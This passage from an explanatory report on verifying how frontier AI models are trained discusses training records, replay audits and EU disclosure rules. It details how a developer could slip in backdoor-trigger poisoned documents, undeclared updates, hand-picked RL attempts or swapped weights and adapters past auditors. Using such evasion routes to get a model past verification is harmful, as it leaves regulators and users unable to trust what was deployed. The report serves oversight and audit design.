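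The record becomes much more useful if someone later discovers the trigger. The auditor can then search the committed data for it, find the documents and see when the model trained on them. The developer can't remove them without changing the Merkle root. But the developer could say that an outsider planted the documents on a website the developer scraped in good faith, and the training record would not disprove this.

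#### An undeclared update during the run

For an update confined to one segment, the auditor's main check is the random replay, which has a 1 percent chance of picking that segment. Per-step hashes don't raise that chance. The memory test adds almost nothing, because 250 short documents would make up less than 0.003 percent of the segment's tokens.

Timing won't reveal the update either. An extra step takes about six seconds, and a run like Meta's stops roughly nine times a day. At that rate, the million steps would include about 600 restarts, and nearly half the segments would contain at least one. The auditor has to treat restarts as routine while making sure none of them hides a discarded stretch of training.

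Meta reported that automated systems handled nearly all of the interruptions and only three needed significant work by staff, so an auditor could probably examine every manual restart closely and replay the training around it. For the routine restarts, the developer could commit to the restart program in advance, and the auditor could check them against the program's log. An extra training step that never appeared as a restart would still escape these checks unless a network counter recorded it.

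The audit also has to account for planned changes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes adding more non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages during the run, and using less of the data that turned out to be of poor quality. Meta also doubled the batch size twice and lengthened the training sequences in six stages. None of these changes is suspicious, but each would need an amendment and extra replays if the developer had committed only to a fixed plan.

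#### A change after the last checkpoint

This is the easiest alteration to detect. The auditor hashes the finished weights and compares the result with the last entry in the record.

Meta's final pretrained model would fail this simple comparison even if its training record were honest, because it is an average of several checkpoints from the last stage of training and doesn't equal any one of them. The record therefore has to include the averaging step. If the developer averaged 20 checkpoints, the auditor could read those 16 terabytes of weights and repeat the calculation in full, with very little computation compared with replaying training.

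The developer must also commit in advance to which checkpoints it will average. Twenty checkpoints have about a million possible subsets, and a developer who could choose among them after training might find one whose average has some convenient property. The developer must likewise commit in advance to the program that converts the weights to a lower-precision format for deployment, so that the auditor can repeat the conversion exactly. The auditor should treat the converted file as a new model with its own hash.

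#### Post-training outside the record

Most developers train a pretrained model further before deploying it, so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests and uses tools. If the record ends with pretraining, the hash of the deployed model won't match it. An auditor would expect that mismatch even from an honest developer, and can't tell from it what the extra training contained.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of post-training. Each round used a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score answers. Meta then fine-tuned the language model on chosen answers and trained it again on pairs of better and worse ones. That makes at least 18 training runs, each of which needs a record. At each stage, Meta also averaged models trained with different data or settings, which adds more runs to record.

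Replaying the fine-tuning would at least take little computation. Meta fine-tuned its largest models for about 9,000 steps per round. If each step covered a million tokens, six rounds would take about 0.35 percent as much computation as pretraining. The auditor could replay all six with less computation than the ten pretraining segments require, and would then see every undeclared update inside the recorded fine-tuning. Replaying every round makes sense because fine-tuning can change a model's behavior late in training and with little computation.

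The data is harder to check than the computation. Most of Meta's fine-tuning data came from models. For each prompt, an earlier version of the model typically wrote between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model picked the best. To confirm one of these answers is genuine, the auditor needs the version that wrote it, the random seed, the reward model and the rejected answers. If the auditor can't see the rejected answers, a developer could generate thousands of candidates, keep one that serves a hidden purpose, and present it as the best of ten. The auditor can't regenerate human judgments. The firm that employs the annotators could sign each batch of judgments before the developer sees it, but the auditor would then have to trust that firm.

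Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also propose letting a developer commit in advance to skipping a training stage, such as reinforcement learning. Every later proof would then check that the recorded run complied. The proofs would cover only that run, so they would not detect reinforcement learning that the developer did later on another cluster.

### Why reinforcement learning is hard to record

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own scored attempts at tasks, so nobody can commit to the data before the run.

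Ten million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take up about 400 gigabytes, half as much as one copy of the weights. Checking that the attempts are genuine is harder than storing them, because the auditor has to load the exact weights that produced each one and regenerate it with the same seed. A rounding difference that changes one token can change everything after it, so text generation must be repeatable too.

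An auditor who regenerated 1 percent of the attempts would almost certainly find a mismatch if the developer had written 1,000 of them by hand, but would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding one if the developer had written ten.

Tool use makes the audit harder because a web search or a query to a live database may return different results an hour later, so the auditor can't reproduce the attempt from the seed. The developer can store every tool response and let the auditor use them to replay the attempt. But this shows only that the model would have acted as recorded if it had received those responses. A developer could invent a web page and train on the model's reaction to it. For tools that run on the developer's machines, such as a program that executes code, the developer can commit to the complete software environment, and the auditor can run the tool again. Outside services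 would have to sign their responses so that the auditor could check where they came from.

Large runs also split the work between machines that generate attempts and machines that update the weights, and neither group waits for the other. An attempt may begin with one version of the weights and arrive for training several updates later, or switch to newer weights halfway through. Network delays determine which attempts end up in which batch. To make the run replayable, the developer has to record which version of the weights generated each part of every attempt, and the order in which the trainer used the attempts. The auditor can then reproduce the calculation, but can't easily tell whether a late attempt was really delayed or whether the developer held it back.

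Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that many methods compare the model with a frozen earlier version to keep it from drifting too far. The record must identify that version. If a trained model does the scoring, that model needs its own training record. Some methods also ignore a token's contribution when its probability has already moved beyond a limit, and a proof would have to check this condition for each sampled token. These are smaller details, and none seems impossible to record.

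### Tying the deployed weights to the audited ones

When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can hash the files and compare the result with the hash the auditor approved. A digital signature on that hash shows who approved it. Most frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access to a service that returns only answers. The service could run different weights, and the signature on the audited file would not reveal this.

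The hash must also cover everything else that affects the answers. A server can load a small LoRA adapter beside the audited weights, which changes the model's behavior without changing the original file. Hidden instructions, or a program that sends some requests to another model, have much the same effect. The auditor should approve a list of every component, and the developer should commit to a new list whenever a component changes.

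An auditor can check a service by recomputing some of its answers. The developer logs a commitment to each request, its answer, the random seed and the model's output probabilities. The auditor later draws entries at random, runs the audited model on them and compares the probabilities, since slightly altered weights may still choose the same words. Recomputing one answer in 1,000 adds about 0.1 percent to the computing bill.

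If the developer used other weights for every request, one check would probably be enough. If it used them for one request in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one. A developer could also leave those requests out of the log. The service could give each customer a signed receipt, which would prove the omission if it didn't appear in the log. This protects customers who check the log, but it won't expose a developer who uses the altered model only for its own purposes.

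A zero-knowledge proof can replace the recomputation if the weights have to stay secret. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), the developer commits to a model and proves that an answer came from it, so a customer can check the answer without seeing the weights. Liang and colleagues estimated that a proof would take 131 seconds for 512 tokens in a model with 13 billion weights. Scaling that up gives more than an hour for the same text in a 405-billion-weight model, which is tolerable for an occasional audit but far too slow for every answer.

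Security features in the chip are faster than recomputing answers. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that confidential computing, which runs programs in a protected part of the chip, could let customers know which model is answering them. NVIDIA's recent chips support it. Harack considers it probably good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it to resist a major power. The developer in this example owns the chips and may have a government's help, so the auditor should still recompute a random sample of answers.

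The proofs for the separate stages must also connect, so that the training proof covers the same dataset that preprocessing produced and the inference proof covers the same model that training produced. Balan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had built a complete pipeline of this kind. They singled out the processing of raw data into training data as a stage that existing systems could not fully verify.

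### What developers publish and what the law requires

As of December 2026, the most complete public training records are for research models, such as Pythia with its published checkpoints and *OPEN-1B* with its hashes of every step. Liu and Sharma have opened a public leaderboard where developers can post certified training runs, though the largest model they tested was about 200 times smaller than the one in this audit. They distinguish open training, where the developer discloses the data and procedure, from open weights, where outsiders get the finished model and its architecture but not the training data. The auditor in this example would need open training, or at least private access to the data and procedure.

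The European Union's AI Act imposes the main legal duty to describe training data, requiring every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary has three parts: general information about the provider, model and types of data; a list of data sources; and how the provider handled copyright and illegal content. Providers list the large public datasets they used and the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers give the amounts of data only in broad ranges.

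The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce it with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The summary helps copyright holders find out whether a developer may have used their work, but it can't replace a training record. It doesn't commit the developer to exact files, a training order or a set of weights, so an auditor can't replay the training. A small website with 250 poisoned documents could easily be among the 90 percent of domains that a large provider doesn't have to name.

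Compliance was also poor at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. None came from major providers, although many of them had released updated models. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models, had published a detailed summary, while leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions.

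The Commission has since begun sending them formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to August 24, 2026. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It had also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, how they monitor deployed models and what access they give outside evaluators. These questions are useful, but they call for descriptions of practices rather than evidence that a particular run produced particular weights.

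The Commission's AI Office can go further by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. These powers might let it obtain whatever checkpoints and logs a developer has kept, but it can't obtain a repeatable training run if the developer never made one.

No frontier developer is known to have let an outsider check a full training record. Harack wrote in April 2026 that evaluators can generally query a model but can't inspect its weights, training data or algorithms. In June, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that no technical means existed to verify developers' claims about their training runs, and that enforcement depended on developers' own reports. Neither statement rules out a confidential check, or one since June.
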